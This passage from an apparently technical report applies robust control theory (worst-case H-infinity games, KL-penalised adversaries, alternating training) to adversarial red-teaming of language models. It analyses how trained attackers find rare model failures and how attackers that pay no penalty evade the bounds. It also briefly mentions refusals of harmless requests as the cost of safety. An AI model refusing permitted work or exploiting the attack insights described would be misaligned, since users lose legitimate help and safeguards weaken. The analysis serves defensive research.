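The term $B^2/R$ measures how strongly the controller can move the state relative to the penalty on its effort, and $C^2/\gamma^2$ measures the same for the attacker. The attacker's term has a minus sign, so it offsets some of the controller's strength. Doyle, Glover and Khargonekar (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, explain that a solution may not exist because of these mixed signs, unlike in the ordinary problem without an attacker. They also note that the worst-case controller approaches the ordinary optimal one as $\gamma$ grows, because the penalty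 on disturbances becomes too large for the attacker to gain from using them.

With several state variables, $P$ and $M$ become matrices:

$$M=P+PC(\gamma^2I-C^\top PC)^{-1}C^\top P,$$

$$P=Q+A^\top MA-A^\top MB(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA.$$

The value of a game starting at $x_0$ is $x_0^\top Px_0$. The continuous-time game in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) has a value of the same form.

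Neither player needs to randomise, because the payoff is convex in $u$ and concave in $w$. Sion's theorem also requires bounded sets of options, which these players don't have. Başar and Bernhard (1991), in *The Discrete-Time Minimax Design Problem With Perfect State Measurements*, resolve this by observing that a quadratic payoff makes extreme moves unattractive, so restricting both players to bounded sets leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

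### A bound against every disturbance

The derivation above also yields the guarantee. If the controller plays $u=-Kx$, then for any $w$ at all,

$$Qx^2+Ru^2-\gamma^2w^2+Px'^2\;=\;Px^2-(\gamma^2-C^2P)(w-w^*)^2\;\le\;Px^2.$$

Add this up over all steps. Each $Px'^2$ cancels against the $Px^2$ of the next step, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\sum_t\big(Qx_t^2+Ru_t^2\big)}_{\text{total harm}}\;\le\;\underbrace{Px_0^2}_{\text{starting state}}+\;\gamma^2\underbrace{\sum_t w_t^2}_{\text{energy}}.$$

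If the system starts at rest and the engineer has found a $P$ that satisfies the equation with $C^2P<\gamma^2$, total harm is at most $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance's energy. The size of a signal is the square root of its energy, so the gain is at most $\gamma$. This bound holds whether the disturbance is random, nonlinear, or chosen by someone who has read the controller's source code, and the engineer doesn't need to have trained against any of these disturbances.

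### The threshold

If a controller's gain is larger than $\gamma$, some disturbance does more harm than the attacker is penalized for. Doubling that disturbance quadruples both the harm and the penalty, and therefore the difference between them, so the attacker's payoff has no upper limit. Let $\gamma^*$ be the smallest gain that any controller can achieve. If $\gamma < \gamma^*$, every controller has an infinite worst case. The system and the cost function determine $\gamma^*$, so training cannot change it.

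Lee and colleagues prove that, in a version of the game that adds random noise, a controller with a finite worst case exists exactly when the Riccati equation has a solution $P$ below the limit set by $\gamma^2$. An engineer can therefore find $\gamma^*$ by trying a value of $\gamma$, lowering it if such a solution exists, and raising it otherwise. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) states that the soft-constrained game at $\gamma^*$ coincides with the problem of minimizing the gain.

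### A system with one state variable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) use a small example in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* to study how training can fail. Its parameters are $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$ and $Q=R=1$. The objective penalizes the attacker by 2.0736 per unit of energy, so the allowed gain is $\gamma=1.44$. Without input from the controller or the attacker, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step.

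The Riccati equation gives $P\approx33.97$. The equilibrium controller has $K=-5.4957$, and the equilibrium attacker plays $w=-Lx$ with $L=0.8834$. Since $C^2P\approx0.76$ is well below 2.07, the bound holds:

$$\text{total harm}\;\le\;33.97\,x_0^2+2.07\sum_t w_t^2.$$

For any fixed $K$, let $a=A-BK$ be the factor by which the controlled state changes at each step without a disturbance. The controller is stable if $|a|<1$. The general formula that Zhang and colleagues give for the gain then reduces to

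$$\text{gain}(K)=\frac{|C|\sqrt{Q+RK^2}}{1-|a|}.$$

When $a$ is positive, the worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction. When $a$ is negative, the controller overshoots, and the worst disturbance switches direction at every step.

The next table applies this formula to the equilibrium controller, two others from the example ($K=-4.6$ and $K=-6.6$), and two reference points. The last column gives the average cost under independent random noise, which is proportional to $(Q+RK^2)/(1-a^2)$.

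| Controller | $K$ | $a$ | Gain | Extra cost under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible gain | −6 | 0 | 0.91 | 15% |
| Equilibrium at $\gamma=1.44$ | −5.4957 | 0.23 | 1.08 | 2% |
| Optimal for random noise | −5.20 | 0.36 | 1.24 | 0% |
| Overshooting | −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 | 49% |
| Weak correction | −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 | 14% |

The controller with $K=-4.6$ is stable when nobody attacks it, since the state shrinks by 37% at each step. But its gain is above 1.44. A steady push of size $w$ holds the state at about $0.41w$ from its target, which penalizes the controller by $3.64w^2$ per step and the attacker by only $2.07w^2$. The difference adds up in the attacker's favor without limit, so the attacker's problem has no solution against this controller, as Zhang and colleagues found.

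Testing with random noise can't reveal this weakness. The controllers with $K=-4.6$ and $K=-6$ have almost the same average cost, but one has the smallest possible gain and the other has twice that. An engineer who tested both with random noise would slightly prefer the fragile one. The overshooting controller shows that stronger correction isn't always more robust. It passes the test at 1.44, but the noise-optimal controller has a smaller gain and a much lower average cost.

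The threshold for this system is $\gamma^*=0.15\sqrt{37}\approx0.91$. As $\gamma$ falls toward it, $K$ approaches −6, the value at which the controller cancels the whole state at every step. Each push then does harm for only one step, and no controller can keep the gain below $\gamma^*$.

### Modelling errors as an opponent

So far the attacker has been outside the system. The small-gain theorem, which Zames proved in 1966, extends the guarantee to disturbances that react to the controller. Two stable systems form a loop when each one's output is the other's input. If their gains multiply to less than 1, a signal shrinks every time it goes around, and the loop is stable.

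*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) applies the theorem to the mismatch between a simulator and the real world. The mismatch takes the system's state and commands as input and produces a disturbance. If the controller's gain is below $\gamma$, the real system stays stable under any stable mismatch with a gain of at most $1/\gamma$, so the designer needs a limit on the mismatch's size but not a model of it.

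In the example, the equilibrium controller tolerates any mismatch with a gain below 0.92. For $K=-4.6$, the limit is 0.52. This limit is exact because the disturbance $w=-2.47x$ has a gain of 0.52 and raises $a$ from 0.63 to 1, so the state never returns to its target.

This matters because a controller can be optimal against random noise and have almost no tolerance for errors in the model. John Doyle proved this in 1978 with a system of two variables in continuous time:

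$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are random noise, and the controller sees only the noisy measurement $y$. The number $m$ is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes to be 1. The cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, and $\sigma$ is the intensity of $w$. The optimal controller estimates the state from the measurements and acts on the estimate. The system is then stable only if

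$$m<1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Both $f$ and $d$ are greater than 4, so an actuator 6.25% stronger than expected always makes the system unstable. With $q=\sigma=9600$, $f$ and $d$ both equal 100, and an error of 0.01% is enough to destabilize it. Doyle showed that the tolerance for a weaker actuator also shrinks toward zero.

Partial observation removes the safety margin here. A controller that minimises the same cost function but measures both variables exactly stays stable even if the actuator has only half its expected strength. The margin also depends on the assumed noise, and designs for the same system can keep large margins if the designer assumes that noise enters only through the actuator. Doyle's result therefore shows that optimality against noise guarantees no margin, so engineers have to check each design.

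### What robustness costs in ordinary conditions

A worst-case controller is designed for disturbances that may never occur, so it incurs extra cost when the only disturbance is random noise. Lee and colleagues compared the controller for level $\gamma$ with the one that is optimal for noise, and proved upper and lower bounds on this extra cost. For a given system, both bounds shrink in proportion to $\gamma^{-4}$ once $\gamma$ is large enough. In the scalar system, doubling the allowed gain from $\gamma=1.44$ to $\gamma=2.88$ cuts the extra cost from 2.1% to 0.13%, about a sixteenth as much. Near the threshold, the extra cost rises to 15%.

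The performance gap between the robust and noise-optimal controllers also depends on how much influence the controller and the disturbances each have over the state. The upper bound on the gap grows when the controller can barely move some part of the state. The lower bound grows when disturbances easily move the system under the noise-optimal controller. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of a two-variable system, the gap widened as the controller's influence over one of the variables fell.

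They also simulated a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight with a linear model. Their controller, designed for a mixture of random noise and a budgeted attack, did about as well under pure noise as the noise-optimal controller, which did best. It beat the noise-optimal, pure worst-case and hybrid designs when an attacker added the worst disturbance within the budget. It also did best when the noise had a slowly drifting average, a condition it wasn't designed for, since the drift was neither purely random nor chosen by an attacker.

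For a language model, a comparable drawback would be refusing harmless requests. The $\gamma^{-4}$ rate comes from the linear equations, so we can't use it to estimate how many such refusals a given level of safety requires.

### What a language model lacks

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) come closest to working with known linear dynamics in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They treat a language model's layers as time steps, the vector of internal activations for the last token as the state, and a vector added to those activations at each layer as the control. They found that each layer responds to small changes in much the same way across different activations, so one matrix per layer approximates that response well. This let them use Riccati equations to calculate how to steer the model, for example away from toxic text, and bound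 the steering error caused by the approximation.

Skifstad and colleagues' equations contain no attacker, though. One could add a $Cw$ term and solve the resulting game, but this would cover only small disturbances to the activations. A real attacker chooses the text and can move the activations far from the point where the approximation holds. Skifstad and colleagues also plan over the layers that produce one token and repeat the process for the next, so their model doesn't describe how a conversation develops. The bound applies to the strength of an internal feature, which may not correspond to harm.

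A measure of energy is also missing, because text has no natural size. A developer could measure an attack by how far it moves the vectors that represent the words, and a gain bound would then require small movements to have limited effects. Researchers can build this property into image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks in which every layer has a known worst-case gain, called its Lipschitz constant. The product of these constants bounds the gain of the whole network. Dividing the top class's lead by this bound (and a constant factor) gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. This certificate takes only one run of the network to compute, but it shows only that the answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can get one too.

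The attention layers in standard language models have no such constant. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for the usual kind of attention grows with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors, so no single number works for all inputs. Capping the length and fixing the vocabulary makes the bound finite, but it may be far too large to use, and replacing even one word can change the input a lot.

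The linear game also has $P$, a single matrix that proves the bound. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard test that takes any controller and searches for such a matrix by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently. For a language model, the counterpart would be a function $V$ that assigns a non-negative number to every conversation $s$, such that for every possible next message $w$,

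$$\text{harm}(s,w)+V(s')\;\le\;V(s)+\gamma^2\,\text{size}(w),$$

where $s'$ is the conversation after the defender replies. Adding this up over the turns would bound the total harm, exactly as before. A developer could train a network to play the part of $V$, but would then have to prove the inequality for every conversation and message. In the linear game, one matrix inequality covers all states and disturbances at once. Brau and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete even for simple feedforward networks, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

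A trained attacker could search for messages that violate the inequality, but as in ordinary red-teaming, a failed search would not prove that none exist. Training against such an attacker doesn't provide that proof either. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training of image classifiers minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the search for the worst input is approximate.

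## Theory: attackers penalised for straying from ordinary text

A single message has no natural size, but an attacker's strategy for writing messages does. Let $P$ be the distribution of prompts that a reference model writes and $Q$ the distribution that the attacker writes. The KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right]$$

is zero when the two are identical and grows as the attacker concentrates on prompts that the reference model rarely writes. Most developers who train attackers with reinforcement learning subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. They want readable prompts, but the penalty also makes the attacker a soft-constrained disturbance in the control theorist's sense, with KL divergence in place of energy. Its best strategy then has a formula, and so does the most harm it can do at a given distance from $P$.

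### The attacker's objective

Let $H(x)$ be the harm that prompt $x$ causes, averaged over the defender's possible responses and scored between 0 and 1. The attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[H(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P),$$

so $\beta$ is a price, in units of harm, for each nat of distance. If the attacker works from a seed prompt, $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions given that seed.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes penalising attackers for straying from ordinary text as a common way to avoid gibberish. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* adds that restricting attacks to readable text makes the search space much smaller. The paper acknowledges that its defender therefore trains only against natural-language attacks, and it leaves other attacks to filters that detect improbable text.

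The game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, even though the attacker's KL penalty doesn't go to the defender. The defender controls neither $Q$ nor $P$, so adding $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ to its payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing any of the defender's decisions. The same argument fails for the defender's own KL penalty, because training averages that penalty over prompts the attacker chooses.

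### Deriving the identity

Reweight the reference model's prompts in the same way as AdvGame's equilibrium defender reweights responses:

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{H(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[e^{H(x)/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $H(x)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\frac{Q^*(x)}{P(x)}$. Substituting this into the attacker's objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*).$$

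KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The best attacker is therefore $Q^*$, and

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[H]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\Big\}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{H/\beta}\big].$$

*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) gives essentially this proof. The proof corresponds to completing the square in the linear game, where the attacker's payoff was a constant minus a multiple of $(w-w^*)^2$. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for $Q^*$ as the optimum for a red-teaming model.

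There is no attacker on the right-hand side. It is an average over ordinary prompts that gives harmful ones exponentially more weight, so a defender that minimises it is preparing for the best penalised attacker without ever meeting one. When $\beta$ is large, the expression is close to

$$\mathbb{E}_P[H]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(H)}{2\beta},$$

which is the average harm plus a small charge for its variability. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the expression approaches the greatest harm on any prompt that $P$ can produce. The average-case and worst-case problems that a control engineer chooses between are thus the two ends of one scale, and $\beta$ sets the position on it.

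### Origins in control and economics

Control theorists reached the right-hand side first, as a way to be cautious about random noise. A controller that minimises average cost can neglect rare, extreme outcomes. Risk-sensitive control instead minimises

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\cdot\text{cost}}\big],$$

which, as *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) explains, gives priority to suppressing those outcomes when $\theta$ is positive. This is the expression above with $\theta=1/\beta$.

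Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied linear systems with quadratic costs and found that the resulting controllers match those for quadratic games. Peter Whittle developed the theory further in 1981. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, connected it to gain bounds. They showed that, among the controllers that keep the gain below a given limit, the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the risk-sensitive controller.

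The link is simplest for Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1, shifting its mean by $w$ creates a KL divergence of $w^2/2$, so the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ equals the linear game's penalty $\gamma^2w^2$ when $\beta=2\gamma^2$. Cui and colleagues use an exponential cost with $2\gamma^2$ in the place of $\beta$, and report that its optimal controller is also optimal in the zero-sum game.

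But an attacker with a KL budget can do more than shift the mean. In an example of Petersen's, the cost is half the square of the noise, which averages 0.5 without an attacker. With a budget of half a nat, an attacker that can only shift the mean raises the average cost to 1. An attacker that can change the distribution in any way raises it to 1.57 by roughly tripling the variance and leaving the mean unchanged.

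Quadratic costs have no upper limit, so their exponential average can be infinite. A Stanford lecture, *Linear exponential quadratic regulator*, uses the term "neurotic breakdown" for the point where risk aversion is so high that every controller's cost is infinite. Red-teaming has no such point, because the harm score is at most 1 and the average therefore cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$.

*Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the expected noise and the actual noise, and also covered nonlinear systems. Economists have used the same mathematics for decision-makers who don't fully trust their model of the economy. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) shows that the penalty weight is the Lagrange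 multiplier for the limit, so for each limit some weight gives the same solution. A developer can therefore think of $\beta$ as setting a limit indirectly. In reinforcement learning, *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) used the equivalence between risk-sensitive and robust control to find a risk-sensitive policy by training against a hypothetical adversary.

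### Failures too rare to be worth attacking

The numerical results from here on are this report's own calculations. Suppose the defender always fails on a certain set of prompts and never fails on others, and the reference model writes a prompt from that set with probability $p$. The optimal attacker's success rate is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the weight that AdvGame uses, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000.

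| How often the reference model triggers the failure | Optimal attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |

The drop comes from comparing a cost with a gain. An attacker that sends only failing prompts, in the reference model's proportions, is $\log(1/p)$ nats from $P$. It pays $\beta\log(1/p)$ to gain at most 1, so the two balance at

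$$p=e^{-1/\beta},$$

which is about 0.000045 here. Failures much rarer than this aren't worth the attacker's while, however good its training. A developer can lower the threshold by reducing $\beta$ or by raising the reward for harm. If a particularly serious failure earns 2 points instead of 1, the threshold falls to $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion.

Common failures also crowd out rare ones. The formula for $Q^*$ gives two equally harmful prompts the same relative probability as they have under $P$. Suppose the defender has two equally harmful failures, one with probability 1 in 1,000 under $P$ and the other 1 in 1,000,000. The optimal attacker uses the rare one in only 0.1% of its attempts, rising to 2% once the developer fixes the common one. Yun and colleagues similarly train the defender periodically on the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. The formula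 does not predict that an attacker will concentrate on a few prompts, so trained attackers that lose diversity are falling short of this optimum.

The attacker's success also depends on whether failures are tied to particular prompts or happen by chance. Suppose one defender always fails on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any prompt. Both fail 0.1% of the time in ordinary use. The optimal attacker succeeds 96% of the time against the first defender, but only 0.1% of the time against the second, because no prompt works better than any other. A developer who measures only the overall failure rate can't tell these defenders apart.

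The threshold for a real training run may be quite different. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker with $\beta=0.04$, which would put the threshold at 1 in 72 billion if harm were worth 1 point. But that attacker uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of attempts and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation, so one success in a group of 16 is worth about 4 points more than a failure. Some training code also averages the KL penalty over a prompt's tokens instead of summing it, which makes the same $\beta$ much weaker.

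The attacker also has to find a failure before training can reinforce it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that a group of attempts provides no learning signal if none of them succeeds, and that almost every group against robust frontier models provides none. For an attacker that starts at $P$, a failure with probability 1 in 1,000 appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16. A failure with probability 1 in 1,000,000 appears in about one group in 62,500. The attacker may therefore miss a failure even when $\beta$ is small enough for the penalty to allow it.

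### A bound on every attacker

The identity gives a maximum over all attackers, so it also limits each one. For any $Q$ and any positive $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H]\;\le\;\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{H/\beta}\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P).$$

Like the gain inequality, this bounds harm by a fixed term plus a coefficient times the size of the disturbance. It applies even to attackers that nobody trained or tested. The $\beta$ in the bound doesn't have to match the one used in training, so we can choose whichever value gives the lowest limit. Petersen uses the same minimisation to calculate the worst-case cost within a KL budget.

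Suppose failures occur at a rate of 0.001 under $P$ and the attacker is 2.3 nats away from $P$. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the failure rate under attack is 54%. The lowest limit is 43%, with $\beta$ at about 0.15. The next table shows the lowest limit for several distances.

| Distance from $P$ | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
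| 2.3 nats | 43% | 20% |
| 4.6 nats | 75% | 38% |

An attacker that restricts itself to one tenth of the reference model's prompts, keeping their proportions, is $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats from $P$. If that tenth contains every failure, the attacker's success rate is still only 1%. It does far better at the same distance by sending failing prompts 43% of the time and other ordinary prompts 57% of the time. This strategy reaches the limit exactly if failures depend only on the prompt, so the failure rate and the distance alone can't give a tighter bound.

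The table also shows that making ordinary failures a thousand times rarer only about halves the limit at 2.3 nats. The limit reaches 100% at a distance of $\log(1/p)$, which is 6.9 nats for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 13.8 nats for 1 in 1,000,000. These distances are for the whole prompt, so 6.9 nats over 100 tokens is only 0.07 nats per token.

### What a developer would need

To use the bound, a developer must specify $P$. A language model is convenient because it assigns a probability to any text, so the developer can estimate a trained attacker's distance from $P$ by sampling the attacker's prompts and comparing their probabilities under the attacker and the language model. Real user traffic would be more relevant, but its distribution is unknown. As Hansen and colleagues note, a finite KL divergence excludes anything that is impossible under the reference. If $P$ consisted only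 of recorded conversations, the bound would not cover new prompts.

The judge also has to be accurate at very low failure rates. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, and the limit at 2.3 nats rises from 43% to 65%. Missed failures are more dangerous because the true harm can then exceed the calculated limit. AdvGame compares pairs of responses, partly because judges' scores for single responses are inconsistent across contexts, but calculating the limit requires a score for each response.

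Measuring rare failures by ordinary sampling takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers adjust the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common. They then weight each response by how likely it was under the original model relative to the adjusted one. This method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

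Their estimates are for individual prompts, but the bound needs an average over $P$. Even harmless rewording can change a prompt's failure probability by orders of magnitude, so a few prompts can't represent the rest. A developer could extend the method by drawing prompts from a trained attacker and weighting them by $P(x)/Q(x)$, but the estimate would usually be too low if the attacker had stopped using some kinds of attack. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the highest failure probabilities seen in testing. Their forecasts can cover up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested, but aren't guaranteed to hold.

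### Attackers that pay no penalty

Even with all of these estimates, the bound covers only attackers within the stated distance, and nothing keeps a real attacker there. Some red-teamers deliberately remove the restriction. The KL penalty consists of two parts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=-\mathcal{H}(Q)+\mathcal{H}(Q,P),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(Q)$ measures how varied the attacker's prompts are and $\mathcal{H}(Q,P)$ measures how improbable they are under the reference model. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, drop the second part and reward variety only when it falls too low. Their attacker therefore pays nothing for writing prompts that the reference model would almost never write.

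A person who always sends the same working prompt is even further from $P$. Suppose each token of ordinary text has an average probability of $e^{-2}$ given the text before it. Any particular 100-token prompt then has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, so always sending it puts the person 200 nats away, even if it reads like everyday English. At $\beta=0.1$, a trained attacker that did this would lose 20 points to the penalty and gain at most 1, while a person can copy the prompt from a website without any penalty.

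## Theory: does alternating training reach the equilibrium?

Alternating training reaches the equilibrium of the linear-quadratic game if the defender starts robust enough and the attacker retrains fully after every small change to the defender. Otherwise, training can destabilise the system, even with exact gradients. In more general games, training can cycle, and no ratio of attacker to defender updates prevents this in every case.

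### The alternating scheme

In the method Pinto and colleagues introduced, the defender trains for a set number of updates against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains against the fixed defender, and the cycle repeats. They chose an attacker that learns because a defender could overfit to one that never changes, but the opponent is still fixed within each phase.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on linear-quadratic games, with the attacker going first. In their scalar system, the defender plays $u=-Kx$ and the attacker plays $w=-Lx$, so each has one number to learn. Starting from $x=1$, the total cost is

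$$J(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-a^2},\qquad a=2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

as long as $|a|<1$, so that the state shrinks at every step. The cost isn't convex in $K$ or concave in $L$, but every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. Training therefore can't settle in the wrong place, but it can fail to settle at all.

### A defender that starts out too weak

The first failure starts from $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. This defender is stable when nobody attacks it, but its gain of 1.91 exceeds the allowed 1.44, so the attacker has no best response. As the attacker trains, $L$ rises until the system becomes unstable. The cost is then undefined, and training can't continue.

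Zhang and colleagues saw this even with a step size of $10^{-10}$, so lowering the learning rate does not prevent it. They call a controller robustly stable if it is stable and its gain is below the allowed level. In this system, that means $K$ is between about −6.66 and −4.95.

### A defender that exploits a fixed attacker

The second failure starts from $K=-6.6$, which is robustly stable but overshoots, with $a=-0.27$. The attacker converges to $L=-2.5606$, which worsens the overshoot to $a=-0.65$ and raises the cost from 48 to 54. The attacker then stays fixed while the defender trains.

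| Defender's $K$ | $a$ with the fixed attacker | $a$ with no attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54 |
| −5.5 | −0.16 | 0.23 | 18 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | 1.13 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −54 |
| −2.93 | 0.997 | 1.38 | −775 |

The defender moves past the equilibrium at −5.4957, and nothing in its training stops it there. The attacker's push was effective against a defender that overshot, but when the defender corrects too little, the same push helps it by moving the state back toward the target.

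The game also penalizes the attacker for that work by subtracting its effort from the defender's cost. Near $K=-2.92$, the harm is about $9.6x^2$ per step and the effort penalty is $13.6x^2$, so every step lowers the defender's cost by about $4x^2$. As $a$ approaches 1, the state dies away more slowly and the penalty accumulates for longer, so the cost falls without limit and the defender has no best response. Zhang and colleagues found that even infinitesimal updates eventually carry the defender past the boundary, where the state grows without limit. Without the attacker's help, the system is unstable well before that, from about $K=-3.78$.

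Solving the same equations for other starting points shows that full best responses converge from any $K$ between about −6.2 and −4.95. Close to the equilibrium, each round roughly halves the defender's error and reverses its sign. From $K=-6.3$, however, the defender's best response overshoots to −4.88, which is no longer robustly stable, and the attacker's next problem has no solution.

The order of training also matters. If the defender trains first against an attacker with $L=0$, it learns the noise-optimal controller, $K=-5.20$, and full best responses then converge. They converge only because that controller's gain, 1.24, is below the allowed gain of 1.44. If the allowed gain were 1.1, the attacker would have no best response to this controller.

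Neither failure can take exactly this form in red-teaming, because the judge's score has upper and lower limits. The defender also usually can't benefit from the attacker's KL penalty, since that penalty isn't part of the defender's reward. The broader problem remains, because a long defender phase rewards whatever beats the current attacker, including behaviour that a retrained attacker would exploit.

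### The double-loop remedy

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to train the attacker to convergence, take one small defender step, and repeat. Both players use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how much the state varies. The defender's update is

$$K_{n+1}=K_n-\eta\,\nabla_KJ(K_n,L(K_n))\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $L(K_n)$ is the attacker's best response to $K_n$ and $\Sigma$ measures the variation of the state.

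They prove that this reaches the equilibrium controller if the first defender is robustly stable and the step size satisfies

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{2\,\|R+B^\top MB\|},$$

where $M$ is the matrix from the Riccati equation, calculated for the first defender. The error shrinks at least in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ defender updates. Every defender along the way is also robustly stable, so the attacker always has a best response. The attacker's own training converges faster, with its error shrinking by a constant factor per update, provided its step size is small enough and it starts from an $L$ that keeps the system stable. $L=0$ is always suitable.

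From $K=-6.6$, the step-size limit is about 0.018, and the largest allowed step takes the defender to $K=-5.78$. Retraining then moves the attacker from $L=-2.56$ to $L=0.40$, so it no longer gives the help that misled the defender in the alternating scheme. The theorem calls for training the attacker to convergence between defender updates, rather than using a fixed ratio of attacker to defender updates.

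The hardest condition to meet may be the starting point. Zhang and colleagues suggest first adjusting the controller to reduce its gain, without training an attacker. They did this from $K=-4.6$ until the gain was low enough. Alternating training then converged quickly, even with only one controller update and one attacker update per round. But the method requires a way to measure the worst-case gain, and for a language model, the worst case is what red-teaming is meant to find.

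The defender's cost gives little warning that the defender is about to lose robustness. In the scalar system, the worst-case cost is about 34 at the equilibrium and only about 48 at the edge of the robust range, but infinite just beyond it. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cost therefore can't act as a barrier that keeps training inside the range. It also proves that suitable updates stay inside anyway in games of fixed length, even when the players learn only from sampled runs.

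The guarantee is still narrow. Referees of the original paper by Zhang and colleagues pointed out that it applies only to linear systems, that the proven rate of convergence is slow, and that a faster variant requires knowing the system's equations. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates unknown equations during play and proves convergence, but it assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal how the system responds. An attacker that repeats itself could violate this assumption.

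Zhang and colleagues also tried updating both players simultaneously with the same step size. To their surprise, this usually worked from robustly stable starts. They haven't proved that it works, and it remains unclear which starting points are good enough. Training also failed from some robustly stable starts when the attacker got several updates per defender update, so a few extra attacker updates don't guarantee success.

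### When the players' interests are not exactly opposed

The double-loop theorem requires a zero-sum game. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) instead gave each player its own quadratic cost. Every point where the gradients vanish is still a Nash equilibrium, but gradient updates can move players away from it in some directions. When they do, players who start at random points nearby will almost surely not converge to it, however small their steps.

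They tested how common this is by sampling 1,000 two-player games for each of many settings. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradients avoid. In two such games, both players started close to the equilibrium, moved away and entered a cycle. Their average strategies over time didn't match the equilibrium either.

In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, by contrast, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium always converges. This gives developers a reason to keep the rewards close to zero-sum, although the result doesn't show how far from zero-sum they can safely be. The players in those two simulations used equal step sizes, so we can't tell from the cycles whether a faster attacker would have helped.

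### How much faster should the attacker learn?

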